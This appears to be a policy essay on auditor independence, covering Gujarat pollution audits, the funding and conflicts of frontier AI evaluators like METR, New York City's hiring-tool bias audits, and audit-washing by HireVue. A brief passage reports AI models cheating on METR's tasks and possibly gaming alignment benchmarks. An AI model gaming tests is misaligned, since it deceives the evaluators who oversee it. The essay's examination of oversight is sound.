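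The four changes were introduced together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They argue that the changes depend on each other. If only pay rose, auditors could keep the extra money without doing better work. With spot checks alone, plants would still choose their auditors, who would therefore still want a reputation for leniency. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of taking measurements.

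The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period the engineers might have started to collude with the auditors. It is still unusually strong evidence, because it measured how a change in auditors' incentives affected the harm that the audits were supposed to reduce.

### How much carries over to machine learning

The reform would suit a hiring screen fairly well. A public body could assign the auditor, pay the fee from a pool, and have a second examiner recalculate some of the impact ratios from the original records. Two competent people using the same records and definitions should get the same number, so a large difference would be evidence of carelessness or fraud.

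Many risks from general-purpose models have no equivalent of a smoke reading or a legal limit. METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR counted cheating. A second examiner who got 71 hours would not have shown that METR was wrong, let alone dishonest. Agreement between examiners may not mean much either. Cotra points out that companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to game them. Two honest examiners could get identical scores on such a benchmark and both be misled.

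A bonus for accuracy could even do harm here. If examiners earn more when their findings match a second examiner's, they have a reason to run the standard tests and avoid looking for unusual harms that the second examiner would probably miss.

Random assignment needs enough auditors who can replace one another. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms took part in the first year. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI. Many of their organisations also specialise, as Apollo Research does in deception and SecureBio in biological risks. Examiners also need time to understand a company, as METR did during its eleven weeks at Anthropic. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where it is costly for an auditor to learn a client's business. Longer assignments seem right for AI developers, though they also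 give auditors and staff more time to become friends.

The Gujarat regulator could also shut down a plant. Honest audits of an AI system may change much less if their readers have no comparable power.

The finding about incentives does carry over to AI audits. The firms that falsified readings under one system reported far more honestly under the other, at the same time and in the same industry. AI auditors are unlikely to be immune to such incentives, and the vaguer criteria they work with make a biased judgement easier to defend.

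### Other ways to pay

AI examiners now get most of their funding from philanthropy and developers. Each alternative would remove some of these ties but create others. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent research into alternatives and for progress by the end of 2026, but they recommend no particular funding model because there is so little evidence.

With a pooled fund, developers pay a levy and a separate body pays the auditors, so no auditor depends on payment from one company. Even a small levy could fund many more examinations than happen now. But if contributions are voluntary, the largest contributor can threaten to stop paying. And if companies still choose their own auditors, they can still look for a lenient one.

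If a regulator assigns auditors, companies can't shop for a lenient one. However, the regulator has to know enough to match auditors to systems, and companies or politicians may try to influence its choices. An administration that wanted a quick release, or disliked a particular company, could assign auditors accordingly. Random assignment would limit this, although someone would still have to decide which auditors are eligible.

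An insurer that underestimates a risk loses its own money, so Brundage and colleagues consider payment by insurers especially promising. But an insurer cares about the losses its policy covers. It may have no interest in applicants whom a hiring screen wrongly rejects if they are unlikely to sue, and it has little reason to study a catastrophe far larger than its maximum payout. Insurers have also asked to exclude AI risks from their policies, and an insurer that excludes a risk won't pay anyone to examine it.

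A government can employ examiners directly and pay them from taxes. According to Brundage and colleagues, Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and annual funding of £66 million. Its budget doesn't depend on pleasing developers, but a government that wants its AI industry to succeed may not welcome bad news about it. Public funding also doesn't guarantee access to models, since Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the institute.

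Business customers could also pay for examinations of the models they use. They have a strong interest in accurate results, but each would rather read a report that another customer paid for.

Philanthropy lets an examiner work without a fee from the auditee and choose subjects that no customer would pay for. But a few donors may fund much of the field, and examiners may hesitate to offend them. The donors may also own shares in AI companies or hold firm views about how dangerous AI is. This was one of the main complaints in 2026.

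### The dispute over frontier evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. He named METR as an example and compared the arrangement to bank supervisors who work inside banks. People then began to argue about whether the available evaluators were independent enough.

The first evaluator Anthropic announced was the consulting company Accenture. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly. Anthropic thinks the money should come from a pool or from government, but said that neither source exists yet. Accenture is also the largest user of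 Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

Accenture would easily pass a 15% revenue test. It earns tens of billions of dollars a year, so even if Anthropic's entire $1 billion went to Accenture in fees, it would be a tiny share of the firm's revenue. Accenture's other services are a bigger problem, because it helps businesses and governments adopt AI, and a damaging report on Claude could make that work harder. As a large customer, Accenture also has a reason to want Claude's faults found, but it might prefer to hear about them privately.

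METR, by contrast, has said that it takes no funding from frontier developers, as Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*. The objections to METR are mostly about personal ties. One of the lead outside investigators of an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also left to work at METR. According to Curi, some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluation groups too close to the leading companies.

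METR replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. AI companies and safety officials argued more generally that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that people who have worked at developers are well suited to evaluating models. This is true, and it is a good reason to use their knowledge, but a weaker reason to let them lead an examination of a recent employer.

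Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges praises METR's candour but argues that under the rules for accountants it would probably have to withdraw from examining Anthropic, since an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally count as conflicted. Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

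The objection about authority is the hardest to answer, because better conduct by METR would not remove it. METR lacks the authority of a bank supervisor, whom the bank cannot dismiss. Anthropic says that evaluators should not depend financially or operationally on the company they examine, but *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the METR team works in Anthropic's offices on Anthropic's equipment. That is a form of operational dependence, though it may be unavoidable when the evidence cannot leave the building. However, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) notes that Anthropic has no veto over METR's conclusions.

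Critics also object to the evaluators' links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good with limited money and time. Some of its donors give heavily to work on catastrophic risks from AI. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve organisations that includes METR. Bak-Coleman describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how people would react if oil companies' investors had paid for the groups that judged the oil companies. METR's own policy is for staff to consider whether an outsider who knew all the details of a conflict of interest would have "materially less trust" in the work, and Bak-Coleman thinks that many outsiders would.

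The complaints about money and about effective altruism suggest opposite biases. A donor who owns shares in a developer gains if evaluators are lenient, while a donor who fears that AI will cause a catastrophe may prefer evaluators who are alarmed. The same donor may feel both pressures, and they won't neatly cancel out. Showing that an evaluator has links to effective altruism therefore doesn't establish which way its reports lean. Bak-Coleman anticipates the reply that some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles and that some former employees have sold theirs. He answers that he is concerned with the structure and whether the public can trust it, rather than with any one person's motives.

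The forum's written standard, AEF-1, requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest. Brundage and colleagues cite it with approval, though Brundage's organisation, AVERI, is a founding member of the forum. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard has large gaps. By his reading, its check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. It also lets donors keep their stakes in AI companies undisclosed, and it cannot stop the hope of future access from influencing a current evaluation. He imagines an evaluator who gives his shares in an AI company to his sister, takes funding from the charity of his father, who was asked to invest in the company, and receives a job offer from the company during the evaluation. Better rules on job offers and relatives would be easy to write, but the hope of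 future access is harder to deal with because disclosure does not remove it.

### Whether reputation and disclosure are enough

Some people would keep the current payment system and rely on evaluators' reputations. An evaluator can't sell reports that nobody believes, so it should value its reputation more than any one client. Disclosing conflicts of interest also helps, because readers can then discount the affected reports. Relying on reputation and disclosure costs little, requires no new public body, and doesn't keep scarce experts out of the work.

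The best evidence for this view comes from Gujarat. In related work, Duflo and colleagues found some sign that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, even in that market. They also expect reputation to work better where a few large firms dominate, because each has more to lose. Brundage and colleagues think publishing the terms of an audit may improve its quality when the client pays.

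Auditors in Gujarat still falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit, despite any premium they earned for accuracy. A reputation for leniency was valuable too, because the plants hired the auditors. Duflo and colleagues add that recent American experience suggests even a market with very few firms needs regulatory oversight to keep reporting reliable.

Reputation also depends on someone eventually finding mistakes. Other researchers could repeat *Gender Shades*, but an evaluator whose best evidence is confidential may be wrong for years before anyone notices, or be right and get no credit. Disclosure has a similar limit, because a reader who learns that an evaluator's spouse works for the auditee knows to be more careful but not how much to discount the conclusion.

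## New York City's compulsory bias audits

Since July 2023, New York City has barred employers from using certain hiring software unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the results are on the employer's website. The city relies heavily on this disclosure to make hiring software fairer. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) describes the law as the first anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems. Several groups have since studied how employers, auditors and the city responded.

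### What the law requires

*Local Law 144 of 2021* (City of New York, 2021) covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to score, classify or recommend people for a job or promotion. The software must also "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which wrote the rules and enforces them, reads this phrase narrowly. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, such as a recruiter's.

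The warehouse screen would be covered by the law because it rejects everyone who scores below the cut-off before a recruiter sees their CV. If recruiters instead read every CV and treated the score as one of three equally important factors, the same software would fall outside the law.

The auditor must calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The combined comparison goes further than the federal guidelines, and in the warehouse example it would give Black women a ratio of 0.54. The required ratios do not cover age or disability. The auditor may leave any group that makes up less than 2% of the data out of the ratios, but must justify this and still report the group's numbers.

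For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. This comparison may have little to do with how an employer uses the scores. Suppose that 500 of the 1,000 men and 400 of the 800 women who applied to the warehouse scored above the median. Both rates are 50%, so the impact ratio is 1.00. But recruiters read only the first hundred names, and the impact ratio for reaching that group is 0.49.

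The rules set no pass mark. An example of a scoring audit from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has 168 applicants and gives Asian women an impact ratio of 0.33, based on only 12 people. An employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool. DCWP's guide to the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), states that the law requires no specific action after a bad result, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

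An independent auditor must be capable of "objective and impartial judgment". The rules exclude anyone who:

- has helped to use, develop or distribute the tool;
- works for the employer or the software vendor at any point during the audit; or
- has a direct financial interest, or a material indirect one, in either company.

The rules require no cooling-off period, so someone could leave a vendor on Friday and start auditing one of its tools on Monday, as long as they had not worked on that tool. The rules also do not specify whether a consultant who advised on making a tool fairer counts as having helped to develop it. Auditors need no licence or approval from the city. The client chooses and pays them, as the factories did under the old system in Gujarat.

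The employer must publish a summary with the audit date, the data source, the number of applicants, the rates and ratios for each group, and the number of people whose sex or race is unknown. It must also tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. These applicants can ask for a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one.

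The penalty is at most $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of using an unaudited tool counts as a separate violation, so a year's use of one tool could cost up to about $547,000.

### Why a missing audit proves little

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search for audits and notices from 391 employers. The students acted as job seekers and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and its pages on two job sites. The researchers checked everything the students found and invited the employers to point out anything they had missed.

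| Employers | Number searched | Published an audit | Published a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With job openings in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without such openings | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

The study found audits for 14 of the 267 employers with openings in the city, but it doesn't show that the other 95% or so broke the law. An employer with no published audit might not use such software, or might give its output too little weight for the law to apply. It might also be waiting for an auditor, have put the audit where nobody could find it, or be hiding a bad result. The employer decides whether the law covers its tool and need not explain that decision to anyone. The 14 audits would mean that 70% had complied if only 20 of the employers used covered tools, but 7% if 200 did.

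Outsiders cannot tell whether an employer that publishes nothing is breaking the law, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One of the others said it had stopped using tools covered by the law for jobs in New York City.

The sample also leaned towards employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent warehouses or restaurants. The students did not submit applications, so they could not have seen any notices that employers sent only to applicants.

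### What the published audits contain

The audits that the Cornell study found were favourable, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Wright and colleagues suspect that employers mostly published good results. Several auditors said in interviews that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. One employer took down an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have stopped using the tool in the city.

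In a larger study, *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected 116 audits by 11 auditors, published up to November 2024, and found that 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. In the Cornell study, 2.3% of ratios were below 0.8. Much of the difference comes from counting audits rather than ratios. An audit laid out like the city's example has 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race or ethnicity, and 14 for combinations of the two. If each ratio independently had a 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.977²³, or about 41%.

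All the low ratios in the larger study appeared when auditors compared applicants by race, or by race and sex together, rather than by sex alone. This is good evidence that comparisons involving race are worth requiring.

Missing data makes even the favourable ratios hard to trust. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown, and in several these applicants far outnumbered those with known details. Suppose the warehouse employer also had 200 applicants of unknown sex. If all of them were women and the screen rejected them all, women's selection rate would fall from 0.25 (200 / 800) to 0.20 (200 / 1,000), and the impact ratio against the men's 0.30 would be 0.67. If the screen selected them all instead, women's rate would be 0.40 (400 / 1,000) and the ratio 1.33.

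Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to the audits that included the necessary figures. In the worst case, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that this case is unlikely, because it assigns all the unknown applicants to one group at a time. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of sexes and races as the rest, the share fell to 28%.

About 16% of the audit reports used invented "test data" instead of real applicants' records. The rules allow this when there are too few real records for a statistically significant audit, but DCWP has set no standard for the test data or for statistical significance. In some of these reports, the auditor had generated applicants' scores at random, and in others every group had the same selection rate. Such an audit can meet the requirement to publish impact ratios without showing how the tool treats real people.

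Other audits contained errors or made exaggerated claims. Auditors disagreed about which group to use for comparison, so more than half of the audits had an impact ratio above 1, which is impossible under the city's definition. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which it failed a tool. Two of the researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns for stronger protection against biased hiring tools, but they published their data so others can check the findings.

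### What auditors said about the work

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other specialists between July and December 2023. Two of the researchers also worked on the Cornell study, so the two studies are not fully independent.

Getting data was one of the auditors' main difficulties. The law makes employers responsible for the audit, but the vendor often holds the records. Auditors said that some vendors resisted sharing them and that some non-disclosure agreements blocked access. The rules also give little guidance on which records to use. One auditor said of a client's data that "we could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results", but denied ever doing so.

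Some auditors guessed applicants' race or sex from their names, although the city prohibits this. One client had no data on sex and assumed that half its applicants were women because women make up about half the American population.

The people interviewed also disagreed about independence. Some thought an auditor could advise the client on fixing problems, while others thought giving such advice disqualified the auditor. Two refused to call themselves auditors for this reason. Some employers had used their own staff, reasoning that another department was independent enough. The final rules appear to forbid this, since they exclude anyone who works for the employer during the audit.

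### How the city checked compliance

The New York State Comptroller reviewed DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. Timko and Schmidt give the fullest summary in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They work for DCI Consulting, which conducts bias audits and could gain from stricter enforcement, but their account agrees with DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

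DCWP had looked at 32 companies with published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, though one company could account for several. These involved the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results. The difference still suggests that DCWP's check was superficial. DLA Piper reports that the department had neither used its own enforcement workbook nor consulted the city's technology office when deciding whether companies had broken the law.

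All 32 companies had published at least something, so the comparison shows how well DCWP read audits but does not cover employers that should have published one and did not.

DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find those employers. The Comptroller's staff tested the complaint process by calling the city's 311 helpline about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. Helpline staff told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. An applicant who doesn't know that software rejected them is also unlikely to call.

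The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted one. According to Timko and Schmidt, it promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, closer reviews of audits and more help from the technology office. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up ways of looking for violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. The city probably could not rule out widespread non-compliance without taking some of these steps.

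### Narrow coverage, weak enforcement or missing standards

The law's narrow coverage probably explains much of the shortage of audits. Most employers that answered the Cornell survey said they were exempt, and auditors described the law's definition as full of loopholes. Before the final rules, civil society groups had warned that the words "substantially assist" would let employers exempt themselves, while industry groups wanted to keep the wording. However, only 26 employers answered the survey, and one that was knowingly breaking the law would probably not have admitted it.

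There is stronger evidence that enforcement was weak, but it is harder to say how much this reduced the number of audits because the city has had no period of strict enforcement for comparison. Even a determined inspector would have to find out how much weight recruiters give to a tool's score, and an employer can describe that weight in whatever way keeps the tool exempt. Stricter enforcement would therefore achieve more if the definition of a covered tool depended on what the tool does, as Wright and colleagues recommend.

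The lack of standards for auditors helps explain why the published audits reveal so little, but not why so few employers published them, since it makes an audit, if anything, easier to obtain. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the rules let auditors decide how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An auditor can use random test data without breaking any specific rule about its quality. But guessing applicants' race and using the employer's own staff appear to break existing rules, so the city could act against those practices without new standards.

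None of these explanations fully accounts for employers that paid for an audit and kept it private. An employer that publishes a low impact ratio may be giving rejected applicants evidence for a lawsuit. Wright and colleagues argue that a lawsuit or federal case can cost much more than the city's fines. Yet the case they cite, over software that rejected older applicants, settled for $365,000, less than the maximum fine for a year. Legal fees and bad publicity would add to that cost, but the employer's decision still depends heavily on whether it expects the city to fine it.

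### The case for the law

One auditor compared the law to "the first pancake", which usually comes out badly but makes the later ones better. The comparison has some merit, because the public can now read more than a hundred audits that employers and vendors might otherwise have kept private or never commissioned. Researchers have used these audits to find specific faults, such as the use of random data, that future laws could prohibit.

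Auditors have also gained practice under the law. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe software that their company, Eticas, built to help employers comply, and offer lessons for other cities and states. Gerchick and colleagues note that firms that often conduct these audits have begun to propose better requirements, for example in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*. These firms would benefit from a larger audit market, but they also know where the current rules fail.

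Some employers may have changed their behaviour too. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that auditing had made clients think about how they use AI, and at least one employer says it stopped using AI hiring tools in the city. This does not show that hiring became fairer, because the recruiters who replace a tool may be more biased than it was. The published audits cannot show whether hiring became fairer either, because employers can withhold bad results and do not have to publish any comparison with human recruiters.

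### Changes in 2026

The city gained more capacity to enforce the law in 2026. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, reports that DCWP has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. Mayor Zohran Mamdani has expanded the department's budget and staff, and it has a new research and analytics division. WilmerHale names algorithmic decision-making as one of Levine's early priorities and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. The city had said it waited for complaints because it lacked resources. The expansion may ease that shortage, but it will not extend the law to exempt tools.

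State legislators have proposed bills that, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips, would close the loophole for employers whose managers play the main part in a decision and let applicants sue employers, developers and vendors. The City Council held a hearing on a package of AI bills on 5 October 2026. Tomkowitz (2026), in *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that several of the bills would require companies to meet standards that nobody had yet defined. The Chamber represents businesses that would have to comply, but Local Law 144 gives some support to its objection.

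The federal decision to rescind the hiring guidelines may also affect what employers publish. Auditors must still calculate the impact ratio, because the city's rules contain their own definition of it. But if employers have less reason to fear federal action over a ratio below 0.8, some may become more willing to publish one, while others may still hold back because rejected applicants can sue.

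## How an audit can make a harmful system look safe

A published audit can mislead readers even if every figure in it is correct. Suppose the employer with the warehouse screen announces that an independent audit found its hiring software fair. The screen satisfies the four-fifths rule for women, but the announcement leaves out how rarely the screen selects Black women and how few applications recruiters read. The announcement encourages people to trust a system that is harming some applicants. Using an examination to make a harmful system look acceptable is called audit-washing or tech-washing.

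In audit-washing, the report may be true, but the company leads readers to infer something false from it. By contrast, it would be fraud if the employer deleted some rejected women from its records before the auditor arrived, and an honest error if the auditor accidentally left out a month of applications. The company's managers may believe their own announcement, so it is usually more useful to ask whether the full report supports it than to guess at their motives.

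Goodman and Trehu gave an early account of the problem in the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022). They compare audit-washing to greenwashing, in which a company earns a reputation for protecting the environment by taking trivial steps. They also use "audit-washing" more broadly, for inadequate audits that give false assurance even if nobody set out to mislead.

### The argument and its weak points

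The case for worrying about audit-washing can be set out in four steps:

1. Readers take an audit as evidence that a system is safe.
2. The auditee can influence the audit's scope, its criteria or what becomes public.
3. The limits stated in the report do not travel with its headline.
4. Therefore, an audit can raise trust in a system without reducing the harm it does.

Some readers take audits as a good sign. After the auditing firm ORCAA examined HireVue's video assessments, Fortune's *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* concluded that HireVue "seems sincere" about dealing with bias and that other businesses should follow its example. But The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021) reports that articles in three other publications accused HireVue of mischaracterising the audit. Those journalists had a reason to read the report closely that a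 personnel manager comparing ten products may not have, though one episode cannot show how most buyers behave.

It is also reasonable to trust a system somewhat more after it passes an audit. Suppose half of all hiring tools are harmful, and an audit passes 95% of the sound tools but only 30% of the harmful ones. A tool that passes has a 24% chance of being harmful, down from 50%. But if vendors can narrow the scope until 90% of harmful tools also pass, the chance is 49%, and passing is almost no evidence that a tool is sound. Readers cannot tell which kind of audit a tool passed, so they give both the same credit.

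Auditees do not always control an audit's scope and publication. Rumman Chowdhury, who founded an auditing company, told The Markup that she had declined work when companies demanded to review her audits before release. HireVue said that ORCAA, not HireVue, had wanted to concentrate on a single use of the software. This is a fair objection to the second step, but the argument can hold without that step, because a narrow audit can mislead readers no matter who chose its scope.

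The public does sometimes learn of a report's limits. HR Brew's *What does an “audit” for bias in automated hiring tech really mean?* (2022), an article for personnel managers, described ORCAA's work as "not a comprehensive audit". But the article appeared more than a year after HireVue's announcement, and buyers who saw only the announcement would not have learned this.

A few cases are enough to show that an audit *can* raise trust without reducing harm, which is all this section concludes. Showing that audits usually do so would take much more evidence. ICLR Blogposts' *Fairness Audits as Theater* makes the stronger claim that today's fairness audits work as "legitimation theater" rather than real accountability. This seems too sweeping, since companies improved their face-analysis software after *Gender Shades*.

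### How it happens

The simplest way to get a reassuring result is to examine very little. An audit can cover only one product, country or year, and the company can still cite it when asked about its conduct in general. For example, Facebook's civil rights audit of 2018 to 2020 covered only the United States, while critics were also scrutinising the company's human rights record in other countries.

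A company can also supply the criteria. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, often settles privacy cases by requiring the company to get outside assessments of its privacy programme. Goodman and Trehu point out that these assessments compare a company with its own goals rather than with an outside standard. They cite Chris Hoofnagle's finding that success in the assessments had little to do with good privacy practice. Google submitted an assessment that suggested perfect compliance during a period when courts had ruled against it several times, including in cases that suggested it had broken federal wiretapping law.

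The assessor in the Google case may have described the privacy programme accurately. A company can have trained staff, written policies and regular reviews and still release a product that breaks the law, so a sound process does not prove a good outcome. Goodman and Trehu see a similar risk in the EU's Digital Services Act. By their reading, auditors under the Act check that a platform has assessed its risks and that its remedies match its own findings, so a platform that overlooked a serious risk could pass.

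Companies can also keep bad results to themselves, as some employers in New York appear to have done. If ten companies each commission an honest audit and the four that fail say nothing, the public sees six audits, all of them passes. Other companies never commission an audit. ORCAA's founder, Cathy O'Neil, told The Markup that she most often loses work because lawyers fear an audit will find a problem the company can't fix, and the company would then lose "plausible deniability". Published audits therefore come disproportionately from companies that expected to do well.

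Finally, a company can call almost any outside check an audit. Humanly, which sells a recruiting chatbot, has another company look for ageist or gender-biased language before it approves new words for the chatbot. According to HR Brew, Humanly considers this an AI audit. The check may well make the chatbot's language less biased, but it would not reveal whether the product treats older applicants or women worse.

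### HireVue

ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers one use of HireVue's software, a set of ready-made assessments for people early in their careers. The software uses recorded interview answers and games to score each applicant on eight qualities, such as communication and adaptability, and then ranks the applicants. The highest-ranked applicants go on to an in-person interview, the lowest-ranked are rejected, and a human reviewer considers the rest.

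ORCAA did the work in April and May 2020. It read HireVue's documents and interviewed HireVue's staff, a client, a fairness researcher, and organisations representing minority and neuro-atypical applicants. It then sorted their concerns by urgency and agreed with HireVue on a list of remedies. ORCAA described the process as "an extended conversation" that it helped facilitate and document. According to The Markup, ORCAA did not examine the code or the data used to train the algorithms. HireVue told HR Brew that its own scientists had run every analysis ORCAA asked for, so ORCAA depended on HireVue for its figures.

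HireVue was setting aside about 5% of videos for a person to score because they contained too little speech for the algorithm. ORCAA's audit usefully found that this rate differed between ethnic groups, mainly because minority applicants more often gave very short answers such as "I don't know". HireVue checked that its training data included enough short answers, then let the algorithm score them, which closed the gap in human review rates. But a human reviewer might have given some of these applicants higher scores than the algorithm did, and ORCAA gives no figures to settle this.

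ORCAA's main finding was that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". It was also open about the limits of its work:

- It did not examine HireVue's custom assessments, which predict outcomes that a particular client chooses, such as sales.
- It described the use it had examined as "not necessarily common or representative" of HireVue's business. It had encouraged HireVue to choose a difficult case.
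- It checked whether the software's scores matched those that trained reviewers or standard tests would have given, but not whether high-scoring applicants did the job well.
- It accepted HireVue's word about which remedies were finished. HireVue had not yet studied regional accents among English speakers.

HireVue (2021) announced the result on 12 January and called the same assessments "a representative use case". ORCAA had written "The assessments work as advertised" about the ready-made ones. When HireVue quoted this, it replaced "The" with its own name in brackets, so the sentence seemed to describe HireVue's assessments in general. The announcement mentioned that ORCAA had examined an assessment for early-career applicants, but left out ORCAA's statement that the audit was not comprehensive.

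The Markup reports that HireVue defended itself by saying it had published the report and named the specific use in its announcement. HireVue also said that the case overlapped substantially with what most applicants go through. That may be true, but readers of the announcement had no way of knowing that the auditor had declined to call the case representative. Alex Engler concluded in *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* (Brookings, 2021) that HireVue had misrepresented the audit.

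The timing of HireVue's announcements gave the audit some undeserved credit. In 2019, AI researchers called HireVue's analysis of applicants' faces "digital snake oil". HireVue stopped using it in new assessments early in 2020, before ORCAA began its audit, but announced the change and the audit on the same day. When ORCAA wrote its report that December, HireVue was still removing facial analysis from older models as each came up for annual review.

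None of this shows that the assessments were harmful. ORCAA's examination probably improved them a little, and most of the fault lies with the announcement. But ORCAA contributed by putting such a broad endorsement at the top of its findings before the study of accents was finished. According to the announcement, the two companies would also keep collaborating on HireVue's products, which gave ORCAA a possible interest in staying on good terms with HireVue.

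### pymetrics

A university team tried to avoid these problems when it examined another hiring company, pymetrics. Applicants play twelve short games, and a model compares their play with that of the employer's best current staff. The company promised that every model would satisfy the four-fifths rule by sex and by race before release. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes how the team tested this promise in the summer of 2020.

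They called their work a "cooperative audit", because they were outsiders whom the company had let in. Their contract contained several safeguards:

- The company paid Northeastern University a grant rather than paying the auditors directly, and paid all of it before seeing the findings.
- The auditors could publish bad results, once the company had had 30 days to fix any problem.
- The company could keep its code, data and internal manuals secret, but nothing else.

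The auditors also kept their tests secret from the company while they worked. Wilson's web page *Algorithm Audits* provides the contract, the budget and a lightly redacted final report. It also includes Wilson's promise not to work for the company's competitors, which protected pymetrics' trade secrets but did not benefit readers.

The auditors had far more access than ORCAA used. They read the code for seven completed projects, five of which pymetrics had picked at random, and had the full data for one. They imagined a dishonest employer who supplied false information about its staff to get a biased model approved, but could not get such a model through pymetrics' checks without it being flagged. They confirmed that the models did not use applicants' sex or race directly. People from different groups skipped different amounts of the games, and pymetrics filled the gaps with median values.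 When the auditors tried other ways of filling them, the model still satisfied the four-fifths rule except when an employer accepted only a very small share of applicants.

The auditors found that nothing in the software stopped a data scientist from releasing a model without running the bias check. Pymetrics relied instead on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist. The auditors judged this reasonable and concluded that pymetrics had passed, subject to the limits they had stated.

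The auditors agreed beforehand not to question the four-fifths rule or examine combinations of sex and race, so the warehouse screen could have passed this audit despite its results for Black women. Wilson and colleagues explain that pymetrics was interested in such combinations but federal regulators did not recognise them. Choosing a less accurate model to meet a standard outside the regulations might have exposed the company to a lawsuit. That risk is a good reason for the company to be cautious about what it promises, but a weaker reason not to measure the difference at all.

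The auditors also did not test whether the games identify people who would be good at the job, which is the question that matters most to an employer and perhaps to a rejected applicant. Wilson told HR Brew that he was not qualified to test this. Sloane, in *The Algorithmic Auditing Trap*, warns that audits can legitimise technologies based on "dangerous pseudoscience". That phrase may be unfair to the pymetrics games, which come from peer-reviewed psychology, but a bias audit cannot settle whether it is.

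A less obvious weakness is that the auditors could not directly check whether the people pymetrics used to test its models for bias resembled the applicants for a particular job. These people were past players who had volunteered their sex and race. Wilson and colleagues were somewhat reassured that the company tested its models again on real applicants after release, but they had not audited that testing, so their reassurance depends partly on the company's word.

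The main critics were Young, Katell and Krafft (2022), in *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*. They objected that pymetrics had funded the work and agreed its scope, and that four of the paper's eight authors, including the chief executive, worked for the company. Wilson also sat on the executive committee of the conference that accepted the paper. They thought the team would probably not have submitted the paper if the results had contradicted the company's claims. They compared the arrangement to medical research, where company-funded studies tend to favour the funder even when the methods are rigorous.

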